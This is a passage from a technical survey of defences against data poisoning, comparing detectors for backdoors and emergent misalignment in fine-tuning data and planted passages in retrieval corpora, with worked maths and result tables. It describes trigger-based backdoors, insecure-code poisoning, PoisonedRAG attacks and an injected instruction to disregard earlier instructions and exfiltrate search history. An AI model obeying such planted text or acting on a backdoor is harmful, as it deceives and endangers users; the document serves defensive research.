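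This check suits fine-tuning corpora, which have separate prompts and answers. The program sorts the answers by some property, for example whether they rhyme, refuse, switch language or contain a link. For each phrase in the prompts, it counts how many answers to prompts containing that phrase have the property and compares the count with the number expected by chance.

In a corpus of 10,000 examples where 1% of the answers rhyme, a phrase that appears in 50 prompts, such as "violet umbrella", would have about 0.5 rhyming answers by chance. Finding 48 would be overwhelming evidence of a link. Smaller counts are harder to interpret because the program tests so many phrases. If a million phrases each appeared in three prompts, about one of them would have three rhyming answers by chance, since 0.01³ is one in a million. An attack that needs a few dozen examples should be easy to distinguish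 from such coincidences.

A phrase can be statistically linked to a property of the responses without any poisoning. For example, "write me a limerick" is linked to rhyming responses because limericks rhyme. The developer must also have thought of the right property to check in advance, and a trigger that is a style or a topic has no fixed phrase to count.

When poison has no trigger, developers can count phrases in the answers instead. *PoisonForge* (2026) tests attacks in which the poisoned answers to one task, such as summarising, mention a chosen name, such as a country's. The prompts are ordinary, but a developer could count names that appear in the summaries and not in the articles. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a link. At a 10% poisoning rate, counting the most common endings would have found all of these answers, so the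 elaborate detectors they compared were tested on an easier target than a careful attacker would present.

#### Embedding outliers

A program can find unusual texts by computing an embedding for each one and measuring, for example, its average distance to its ten nearest neighbours. A text with a large distance is unlike anything else in the corpus, while a group of texts with very small distances may come from one template. Gibberish and off-topic texts tend to stand out, but a poisoned maths question is close to the other maths questions, so this method can miss it.

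Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three more elaborate detectors on this kind of poison. They mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 benign ones from a collection of maths problems. The poison made the fine-tuned model more likely to reveal questions that other people had contributed, but it was not a backdoor. Each poisoned example looked like an ordinary request for a maths question with a suitable reply.

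CVDD learns several reference points that describe normal text and scores each example by how poorly it fits them. DATE trains a model on artificial tasks about individual tokens and whole sequences, then picks out texts on which the model does badly. SIK converts embeddings into a sparser form that makes isolated texts easier to separate. The researchers set all three to flag 2% of the examples. They also asked a language model to judge whether each example was relevant, responsive, safe and respectful of privacy. The table gives the recall for each setting.

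| Method | Prompts only | Answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 38.8% | 14.3% |
| DATE | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | not tested | not tested | 4.1% |

Five of the nine detector settings found no poison. Flagging 2% of the examples at random would have found about 2% of the poison, so SIK's best result was no better than chance. The judge's precision was 1.7%, slightly lower than random picking would give.

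DATE's 40% is less impressive than it looks. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, and the 100 poisoned examples used only five topics, so probably only five distinct poisoned prompts remained. DATE would then have found two of the five among the roughly one hundred prompts it flagged. Deduplication also removed a useful sign of poisoning, since a few near-identical prompts had appeared 20 times each with different answers.

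CVDD's best setting had a precision of 36.9%, which is respectable when only 2% of examples are poisoned, but it missed about 60 poisoned examples. With only 50 poisoned examples, Qwen2.5-14B reproduced 8.84% of other people's questions almost word for word, up from 2.38%. A model trained on data screened with the best of these detectors would therefore probably still leak such questions.

### Spectral signatures

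An embedding from an existing model may place a poisoned text among clean ones, but a model trained on the poison could represent it differently, because the trigger predicts the planted answer so well. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a detection method on this idea. They developed it for image classifiers, where the attacker adds a small mark to some images and gives them a false label. It works as follows:

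1. Train the model on the suspect data.
2. For all the examples with one label, record the model's representation of each, R(xᵢ), from one of its later layers. This is a list of numbers, like an embedding.
3. Centre the representations by subtracting their average, R̂, from each.
4. Find the direction v along which the centred representations vary most. Mathematically, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has one centred representation in each row.
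5. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned ones expected. Repeat for the other labels and retrain the model from scratch.

Suppose one label has 95 clean examples centred on 0 and 5 poisoned ones centred 10 units away, and each group has a variance of 1 in every direction. The overall average lies at 0.5 on the line between the two centres. An example at the clean centre scores 0.5², or 0.25, and one at the poisoned centre scores 9.5², or about 90. Step 4 finds this line because the poisoned group adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance along it, making the total 5.75, compared with 1 in any perpendicular direction.

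Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

The left side is the squared distance between the two groups' averages, σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction, and ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. When the condition holds, there is a cut-off that all but a fraction ε of the poisoned examples exceed, while less than a fraction ε of the clean examples do.

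The condition requires the gap between the two groups' averages to be at least σ√(6/ε), or 6σ²/ε when squared. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most a share ε of a group lies more than σ/√ε from its average along a given line. Fitting one such margin for each group takes a gap of at least 2σ/√ε, or 4σ²/ε when squared. The increase from 4 to 6 allows for the direction found in step 4 not pointing exactly from one group to the other.

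| Share of examples poisoned | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11σ |
| 0.1% | 77σ |
| One in a million | 2,449σ |

A gap of 11σ is plausible for a strong trigger, but 2,449σ is not. If a model represents each text with 4,096 numbers, a typical clean text lies no more than √4,096, or 64, σ from the average, so the poisoned texts would have to be nearly 40 times as far away. With limited data, the proof also requires a number of examples proportional to 1/ε, which is 50,000 times as many at one in a million as at 5%.

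The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so detection may succeed with a smaller gap. If the clean examples followed a bell curve, only one in a million would lie more than about 5σ from the average along any given line, and the margins could be much narrower. But the method would still have to find the right line. At one in a million, the poisoned group in the worked example adds only 0.0001 to the variance. Ordinary differences in topic, length or language would add far more, so step 4 would pick one of them instead. The poison would need a gap of about 1,000σ to add as much variance as clean text has in a direction where its variance is σ².

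Dividing the corpus by source can help. If 250 poisoned documents came from a source that supplied 2,000, they would make up 12.5% of it, and the gap needed would fall to 7σ. This does not help when the poison is spread thinly over many sources.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a label with 5,000 clean ones, and one round of removal usually caught all or nearly all of the poisoned ones. In the worst case they report, 57 of 250 remained, but after retraining, the backdoor worked on only 2.0% of marked images, close to the 1.2% that a clean model got wrong. The method failed on the raw images, which suggests that it needs the trained model's representation.

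NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2018, though even after the researchers replied, one reviewer was still concerned that they hadn't tested whether harmless outliers would fool the method. Other researchers soon found attacks that left too small a gap for it to detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images that closely resembled clean images of the same label in the model's representation. Of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, the method flagged 135, and in most tests none of those was poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which label to search.

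### Activation clustering and the results on language models

Activation clustering, introduced in 2018, starts from a trained model. It records the activations in the model's last hidden layer for each training example, reduces each set of activations to a few numbers, and sorts the examples into two clusters. If the model reaches its answers differently for poisoned examples, they should form their own cluster, usually the smaller one.

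Both methods can fail even on images. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a test on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate, in which clustering caught none of the poisoned images. The spectral score ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one only 54.5% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The researchers could not explain the spectral failure.

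Language models add further difficulties. Chatbot training text has no labels to divide it by, and training a large model just to screen its corpus takes as much computation as the training run the screen is meant to protect. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) avoids this extra training by applying the spectral method to embeddings from a small existing model. But a model that never trained on the suspect examples can't have learned the trigger from them, so the signal that Tran and colleagues relied on may be missing.

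*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested spectral signatures and activation clustering on three small models that write code from descriptions. The poisoned examples had no trigger. They kept each task's description but replaced the safe code with insecure code that does the same job. The best F1 score was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering, both when 20% of the data was poisoned, which is far more than an attacker would need. On clean data, spectral signatures flagged 10% of the examples, and activation clustering flagged 1% to 61%, depending on the model and settings.

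A scanner that looks for known security flaws in code did better. When 20% of the examples were poisoned, it caught 149 of the 240 poisoned examples with 38 false alarms, an F1 score of 0.70. At 5%, it caught 35 of 60 with 80 false alarms. The scanner doesn't depend on how the model represents the code, but it can only find flaws that someone has written a rule for.

Clustering did much better when there was a trigger. Zhao and colleagues tested CUBE, which trains a model and clusters its internal representations, on their 16 combinations of trigger and dataset. It caught at least 98% of the poisoned examples each time and cut the attack success rate to zero. But it also discarded clean examples, nearly half of them in the worst case. Its F1 scores ranged from 31% to 71%, which implies a precision between about 19% and 55%.

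That may be acceptable for a fine-tuning corpus whose owner has data to spare. Zhao and colleagues also found that clustering becomes unreliable when poisoned examples are too few to form a group, or when they outnumber the clean ones. The lowest share they tested was 1%, 10,000 times the one-in-a-million rate.

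## Scoring training examples by their effect on a model

Suppose a fine-tuning example asks for a program that saves a file, and the answer is working code that also lets every user of the computer change that file. The text is polite and fluent, and resembles thousands of other coding examples. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning on such examples can make a model give malicious advice in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nobody could predict that effect by reading the examples one at a time.

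A developer can screen a text by asking what training on it would do to the model, instead of whether the text looks bad. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Follow the Gradient*, using the gradient as their measure. The loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and the gradient lists how much the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so developers can use the gradient to predict how an example would change the model before they train on it.

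### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more, without retraining. Training on N examples looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L. Suppose the developer gives one example z, with loss ℓ, a small extra weight ε. The best parameters shift by some amount Δ, and at the new minimum the total gradient is zero:

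∇L(θ + Δ) + ε∇ℓ(θ + Δ) = 0

For a tiny ε, the first term is approximately HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how fast the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters move. The second term is approximately ε∇ℓ(θ). Solving for the shift gives

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇ℓ

Let f be a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular toxic reply. It changes by ∇f · Δ, and dividing by ε gives

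influence of z on f = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

The rightmost term, ∇ℓ, is the push that the example gives each parameter. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts this push into a change in the parameters, which is small where the rest of the corpus tightly constrains them. ∇f then converts the parameter change into a change in behaviour. Removing the example changes f by about −1/N times its influence.

A toy model has two parameters, one for how rudely it writes about cooking and one for how rudely it writes about stamps. Overall rudeness f is their sum, so ∇f is (1, 1). The corpus has many pages about cooking and few about stamps, so the Hessian is diagonal, with an entry of 4 for cooking and 0.5 for stamps. The table compares two rude comments by influence and by two simpler scores that leave out the Hessian.

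| Training example | Gradient ∇ℓ | Product, −∇f · ∇ℓ | Cosine | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very rude comment about cooking | (−2, 0) | 2 | 0.71 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |
| Rude comment about stamps | (0, −1) | 1 | 0.71 | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 |

The stamp comment has half the gradient but four times the influence, because few other pages counteract its effect on the stamp parameter. In a corpus of 1,000 examples, removing the comment would lower f by about 0.002. A parameter tied to a backdoor trigger is an extreme case, since almost no clean text contains the trigger.

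Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impossible for a large model. According to *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the Hessian of a single layer has as many entries as the square of the layer's parameter count. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that is about 280 trillion. Researchers usually use an approximation called EK-FAC, which involves three simplifications:

1. Treat each layer separately and ignore how layers interact.
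2. Within a layer, assume that the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs. Two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, about 34 million numbers in total, then stand in for the full Hessian.
3. Keep the directions that these two matrices give, but estimate the curvature along each direction from data.

This makes the Hessian manageable, but *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that searching many training examples for the influential ones also takes a lot of computation. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers usually stop training a language model before it does.

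These scores can be unreliable. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that EK-FAC did poorly at finding relevant examples for Pythia-2.8B, and that rerunning it with the same settings sometimes gave different results. That test searched only 400 training examples, so there may have been few relevant ones. In small models, a high score often means only that two texts share words.

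### IF-Guide and toxic tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used influence to look for the training text that makes a model toxic. They used the Detoxify classifier to select toxic prompts and completions from RealToxicityPrompts, then scored each training document by its average influence on those completions. The plain version of this method failed when they trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, removed the highest-scoring documents and trained it again. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half reduced it by a third but raised perplexity on clean text by 21%.

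One reason was that high scores often went to punctuation and words such as "the", which help a model write anything, toxic or not. The team therefore subtracted each text's influence on harmless completions from its influence on toxic ones, which largely cancels the effect of common words. They also scored single tokens instead of whole documents. They selected tokens in the top 1% of scores and the tokens on either side, starting with documents that had many high-scoring tokens and stopping at 2% of the corpus.

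IF-Guide then keeps the selected tokens in the training data but penalises the model for giving them a high probability, which is a stronger intervention than filtering them out. The table shows results for a model with a billion parameters. The toxicity columns give the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, according to Detoxify and to a second classifier trained to recognise subtler abuse.

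| Treatment of the corpus | Toxic (Detoxify) | Toxic (subtler abuse) | Perplexity on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 56.3% | 18.7 |
| Remove documents with listed words | 44.8% | 45.5% | 18.5 |
| Remove documents that Detoxify flags | 35.7% | 41.0% | 18.6 |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 23.0% | 22.2 |

IF-Guide clearly reduced toxicity the most, but it is impossible to tell from these runs how much of the gain came from selecting text better. The filters only replaced flagged documents with clean ones, while IF-Guide trained the model against the text it selected. Penalizing the tokens that a classifier flags might also have worked well. Detoxify both selected the reference examples and scored the output, so the second classifier, which shows a smaller gain, is probably the fairer measure.

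Perplexity rose by 19%, a considerable loss of quality. Coalson and colleagues attribute this to the small training corpus and expect a smaller increase with larger ones. When they applied the penalty while training an existing model further, perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

Scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter Llama model took 145 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor. Switching to Pythia-160M and taking some shortcuts in the arithmetic cut this to 7.5 hours, and the tokens it selected worked nearly as well for the larger models. At that rate, scoring the 5.9 trillion tokens used to train Olmo 3 would take about 44,000 processor-hours. A large developer could afford that, but nobody has shown that a model this small can choose tokens for a model hundreds of times its size.

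### Comparing gradients

A score that takes less computation leaves out the Hessian and compares an example's gradient with the gradient of a known bad reply. If the two point the same way, training on the example also makes the bad reply more likely. In the table of rude comments, the dot product of the gradients puts the cooking comment first because its gradient is larger. The cosine ignores gradient size and ranks the two comments equally. Neither score accounts for how weakly the corpus constrains the stamp parameter. Ignoring size does prevent a few sentences with very large gradients from dominating the ranking, which is the reason *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) gives for normalising influence scores.

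Even without the Hessian, storing a gradient with billions of entries for every example is impractical. Reddy and colleagues compute gradients only for the last four blocks of layers in a 600-million-parameter model and compress each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning collection, in about an hour on eight H100s.

Researchers tested the idea on insecure-code data from work on emergent misalignment, using 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. The reference set consisted of harmful replies that the fine-tuned models had given to questions unrelated to code. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time with a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time with a Qwen model, against 50% by chance. Both models had already trained on the insecure code, so the results are better evidence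 that the method can trace damage to its source than that it can prevent damage.

The team then screened Tulu 3 before fine-tuning three small models on it. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of 43,469 unsafe replies from a public safety dataset. For comparison, they separately removed the 20% that an 8-billion-parameter language model judged least safe. The table gives the success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request.

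| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Filtered by judge | Filtered by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge's filter barely helped, while the gradient filter helped every model without much loss of ability. But even after the gradient filter removed nearly 188,000 examples, attacks still succeeded at least 30% of the time. Surprisingly, worked maths answers with failed runs of Python code and arithmetic problems told as stories were over-represented among the removed examples. Reddy and colleagues say that these patterns are only suggestive and that they haven't shown that such examples weaken safety.

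There is stronger evidence that harmless-looking examples can make a model less safe. He et al. reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful replies and not those of safe ones, raised a model's attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 benign examples chosen at random. Many of the chosen examples were lists or maths questions, which a toxicity filter would not flag.

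### Persona vectors

Screens can also use a model's activations, the numbers that its layers produce while it reads a text. Anthropic's work on persona vectors, published in 2025, starts from the finding that traits such as malice or flattery correspond roughly to directions in these numbers. A simple way to find a direction is to average the activations over replies that show the trait, do the same for replies that don't, and subtract one average from the other. If v is the direction and a(x, y) is the average activation when the model reads prompt x with reply y, the simplest score for a training example is its projection:

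score = v · a(x, y)

A better score subtracts the projection of y′, the reply that the model would have given to the same prompt:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Suppose a prompt asks for a villain's speech. The training reply's projection onto malice is 3.0, and that of the model's own reply is 2.9. The difference is only 0.1, so training on the example would add little malice beyond what the model already produces on request. For a cruel reply to a question about a recipe, the projections might be 3.0 and 0.2, a difference of 2.8.

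*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes strong correlations in the original work between such projections and how far a model's personality shifted after fine-tuning. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) checked the scores by removing examples and retraining. They used four datasets, each half benign and half bad. The bad halves consisted of offensive opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and maths answers with mistakes, respectively. They measured how "evil" a language-model judge rated the fine-tuned model's replies.

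Projection matched or beat influence functions on the opinions and the medical advice, which are close in content to evil replies. On the maths mistakes, the simple projection sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and the difference score was less reliable than influence functions. A wrong sum probably produces similar activations to a right one, even if training on many wrong sums changes how the model behaves elsewhere. Projection therefore works worst on data that a toxicity classifier would also struggle to flag.

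Kowal and colleagues got their best results from a combination they call Concept Influence, which uses the influence formula but takes f to be the projection onto the trait instead of the probability of one reply. Influence functions often pick out text that shares incidental words with the reply, and Concept Influence avoids this. For example, one model gave violent advice about revenge that happened to mention identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence traced the advice to groups of training text about legal terms, tax relief and dining, whereas Concept Influence traced it to text about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

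The simple projection was enough on an ordinary collection of volunteers' conversations. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised a model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples with the safest projections gave the same benchmark score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. The benefit is modest because both evil scores are low.

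### Loss as a warning sign

Training already computes the loss, so it is a convenient way to score examples. A model might reach a low loss unusually quickly on planted examples that share a trigger, because they teach one simple rule. Its loss might stay high for longer on examples with wrong or contradictory answers, because they fit no rule. The two kinds of bad data would then be at opposite ends of a ranking by loss, and a developer would have to guess which end to remove.

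A filter that wrongly assumes poisoned examples have higher loss than clean ones can remove clean data and keep the poison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that removes high-loss examples, using a model that had trained on poisoned fine-tuning data for two epochs (passes through the data). In one task, a random poisoned example had a higher loss than a random clean one only 2.9% of the time, and in two others this never happened.

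Removing the examples with the *lowest* loss would have worked almost perfectly on those tasks. But the comparison used equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. In a real corpus, many short or formulaic clean answers also have low loss, and they would far outnumber the poisoned examples.

Loss was also a poor guide in data without a trigger. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found that neither an example's loss nor its length predicted much about its contribution to emergent misalignment. Neither study tracked the loss of individual examples throughout training, so it is unclear whether learning an example late is a warning sign in language models.

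### Tests on the same data

The fairest way to compare scoring methods is to apply them to the same dataset, remove the examples each one ranks highest, and train the model again. Paulo and colleagues did this with 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made a 7-billion-parameter model give misaligned answers 45% of the time. They used 12 training runs for each filter.

| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers |
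|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to the WildGuard classifier | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

All of this advice was bad, so a classifier for harmful text had little to tell apart. When the team mixed in an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly, yet it was no better than influence scores at choosing what to remove. Cosine similarity between gradients did nearly as well as the full EK-FAC calculation with much less computation. Scores from one model also helped filter data for another, but less than the second model's own scores did.

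Removing the most influential fifth of the data still left a badly misaligned model. Training on a well-chosen 5% could produce as much misalignment as training on all of it, so a developer who finds a batch like this should drop the whole batch instead of trimming it.

Xiao and Aranguri compared three scoring methods on data that nobody had deliberately poisoned, the 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected replies used in training OLMo 2. Before training on these pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model almost always refused harmful requests that ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Afterwards it complied with 7.6% of them. The cause was a set of pairs in which the harmful reply was preferred to the refusal. The researchers ranked all the pairs by each method, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained the model again.

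| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Gradient similarity | $320 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Activation direction | $30 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Toxicity, rated by a language model | $500 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The judge and the gradients did best when the researchers removed few pairs, and the activation direction did best when they removed many, so a developer willing to lose only 1% of the data would choose a different method from one willing to lose 8%. The judge did well in this case because the bad replies were openly harmful, unlike the insecure code. Filtering by provenance did better still. When Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair whose preferred reply came from the four source models most over-represented among the highest-ranked pairs, the rate fell to between 1.2% and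 3.3%, depending on the ranking they used to identify the models.

For planted backdoors, the best comparison comes from the 16 combinations of trigger and dataset on which Zhao and colleagues tested CUBE. They also ran GraCeFul, which clusters examples by their gradients, and their own method, GradSentry. GradSentry takes an example's gradient for the model's output layer and splits it into independent directions. If p₁ to p₁₆ are the shares of the 16 largest, the score is

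(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) ÷ log 16

A gradient that lies almost entirely in one direction scores near 0, and one spread evenly over all 16 directions scores 1. Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example has a more widely spread gradient because it must teach the model both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and planted answer.

| Method | Recall | F1 score | Seconds per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
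| CUBE | 98–100% | 31–71% | 249–964 |
| GraCeFul | 89–100% | 94–100% | 194–584 |
| GradSentry | 100% | 70–99.9% | 99–209 |

GradSentry flagged every poisoned example, and none of the models trained on the filtered data had a working backdoor. Its precision was at least 95% on three datasets, but on the fourth only a little over half of the examples it flagged were poisoned. It also worked when poison made up 90% of the data, where clustering is unreliable. But every attack that Zhao and colleagues tested planted the same ending, so the score may partly reflect how abruptly that ending follows an ordinary answer.

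### The cost and the need for a target

These scoring methods differ more in what the developer has to supply than in how long they take to run. The timings below come from different models and machines, so they are only a rough guide.

| Score | What the developer must supply | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Examples of the unwanted behaviour | 1,161 seconds per 1,000 examples, not counting the inverse Hessian |
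| Gradient similarity | Examples of the unwanted behaviour | About 30 milliseconds per example with a small model |
| Projection onto a trait | A direction for the trait | 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, or 142 with the difference score |
| Loss | A guess about whether poison has high or low loss | Available during training |
| GradSentry | A training set with the prompts and answers | 20 to 50 milliseconds per example |

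The central weakness of influence, gradient similarity and projection is that they need examples of the unwanted behaviour as a target. If a developer worries about malicious advice, examples are easy to find. But if someone has planted the rhyming answers that follow "violet umbrella", the developer has no reason to collect rhymes as examples of unwanted behaviour and doesn't know which trigger to pair with them, so these methods have no target. A developer who guesses the behaviour but not the trigger has a better chance, since harmful answers may resemble one another whatever triggers them. The studies above don't establish how well that works, because they either targeted general harm or built their reference examples after seeing the problem.

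Scoring can fail even when the target behavior is known. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to trace a model's preference for a particular animal to lists of numbers that another model had generated, using queries written for that animal. Scoring whole examples by influence worked well for a Qwen model, weakly for a small Llama model, and hardly at all for OLMo 3 except with one animal. Cosine similarity had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

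Xiao and Aranguri found a partial way around the problem. They collected OLMo 2's replies to ordinary user prompts before and after preference training, and grouped the changes by how closely they resembled the training pairs. The groups revealed bolder headings, longer replies to greetings, and the compliance with harmful requests, none of which they had specified in advance. But the developer must train the model first, and a person must interpret the groups. The prompts must also trigger the behaviour. A random sample included some requests with word limits because users often add them, but it would probably miss a rare trigger such as a mention of a violet umbrella.

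GradSentry needs no target, but it relies on an assumption about what poison looks like. Reddy and colleagues point out that GradSentry and GraCeFul were both designed for backdoors with an explicit trigger and a fixed response. The insecure code that causes emergent misalignment and the thirty pages about Lake Orrin have neither.

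## Screening a retrieval corpus

The scores in the previous section estimate how training on a text would change a model, but a passage in a retrieval corpus can change an answer without any training.

### How a planted passage reaches an answer

Most retrieval systems split documents into passages and compute an embedding for each one in advance. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and scores every passage by how close it is to the question:

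s(Q, T) = f_Q(Q) · f_T(T)

Q is the question, T is a passage, and f_Q and f_T are the models that embed them (one model may do both). The system takes the k passages with the highest scores, often five or ten, and prompts the language model to answer from them.

To succeed, a planted passage has to rank among the top k results for a query and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. It competes for rank only with passages on the same subject, so a large corpus gives little protection. Adding a million pages about gardening doesn't make a false page about printers less likely to be retrieved for a question about printers.

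A poisoned passage takes effect as soon as the system indexes it and stops as soon as the operator deletes it, but the operator has to identify it first. A log of the passages used for each answer helps the operator find it and shows which earlier answers need correcting.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured how few passages an attacker needs. They took 100 short factual questions from each of three public question sets, picked a wrong answer for each question, and added five poisoned passages per question to the matching document collection. The system retrieved five passages per question, and an attack succeeded if the reply contained the wrong answer. The table gives the success rates with Google's PaLM 2 for this attack and two simpler ones. One uses passages that instruct the model to give the wrong answer, and the other uses passages that assert the wrong answer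 but have no added text to help the search find them.

| Question set | Clean texts in the database | Full attack | Planted instructions | Plain false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 62% | 69% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 71% | 57% |

In the smallest database, five passages are about two in every million. Across the eight language models tested, the full attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of the questions, even though the attacker had no access to the retrieval model.

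These figures describe a severe case, in which the attacker knew the questions in advance and the five planted passages made up nearly all of the five that the system retrieved. The success rate fell when the system retrieved more than five passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only when the planted passages outnumber those that support the correct answer.

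The attack's success also depends on the language model. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with ten retrieved passages, five of them planted. It succeeded on 77% to 87% of questions with Llama-2-13B, but on only 23% to 40% with GPT-4o.

### Checks when a document enters the corpus

An operator can often find out who wrote each document in a retrieval corpus, which is rarely possible with web-scale text. On a company's internal wiki, for example, the operator can keep pages written by new accounts out of the corpus until someone has reviewed them. This would not stop an insider with a trusted account.

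Some chatbots have echoed claims from the Pravda network. Its sites should be fairly easy to block in chatbots that search the web. A list of addresses would cover most of them, and a near-duplicate check could link new sites to those already listed. The list would not stop an unrelated site that repeats the same story in its own words. Blocking can also leave the chatbot with nothing to retrieve on a subject that few other sites discuss. The chatbot should then say that it found no reliable source.

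A retrieval corpus can contain bad sources even when no one has attacked it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable pages in its index.

Toxicity scorers and near-duplicate checks work on passages much as they do on other text, and they still miss polite or reworded claims. A filter for high perplexity can remove clean documents before poisoned ones. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) reports perplexity measured with GPT-2, a small older model, on documents from the Natural Questions collection. Clean documents had a perplexity of 143. Attacks that add odd strings of tokens raised it as high as 12,021, which any filter would catch, but two attacks that add fluent text lowered it to 119 and 74.

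Some planted passages contain instructions to the model instead of false facts. Xiang and colleagues give an example that tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions and send the user's search history to an outside address. If the assistant can send messages or run programs, the harm can go well beyond a wrong answer.

Instructions are also easier to detect than false facts, because ordinary documents rarely address an AI system. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught planted instructions with very high recall and few false alarms. An operator can run such a detector on every new document and hold back whatever it flags. Articles about this kind of attack and guides to writing prompts will trigger it too, so somebody has to review the flagged documents. The operator should also strip out invisible Unicode characters, since some attacks hide text in them.

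### Checks while the system searches

Some planted pages are irrelevant to the question and rank highly in the search only because the attacker added text to them. Pathmanathan and colleagues designed two defences that try to cancel that text's effect.

RAGPart relies on the fact that a piece of a document usually has an embedding close to that of the whole. It works as follows:

1. Split each document into five fragments and embed each one separately.
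2. Form every possible group of three fragments, which gives ten groups, and average the embeddings in each group.
3. Run the search ten times, each time using one group to represent each document.
4. Keep the documents that appear most often in the ten lists of results.

Suppose the added text covers two of the five fragments. Nine of the ten groups contain at least one of these, but only three contain both. If one poisoned fragment can't raise a group's average enough to get the planted page listed, the page appears in at most three of the ten lists and loses the vote. If the text covers three fragments, seven groups contain at least two, and the defence fails. Even in the favourable case, the vote gives no strict guarantee, because the system returns several documents and a planted one may be among those ranked below the top.

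RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs. In each document, it hides each short stretch of text in turn and recomputes the document's similarity to the question. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by more than a set amount, that stretch stays hidden. RAGMask then ranks the documents again with those stretches hidden.

The team tested both defences with four retrieval models on 512 questions, using Natural Questions and FiQA, a collection of 57,638 financial documents. They added text to three irrelevant documents per question and counted how often the models retrieved at least one of them. The table's first row covers the attack that was hardest to stop, and the other two rows are averages over the four models.

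| Share of questions | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returns a planted page | 70–95% | 3–14% | 4–8% |
| Search returns a good page (Natural Questions) | 74% | 49% | 61% |
| Search returns a good page (FiQA) | 59% | 39% | 44% |

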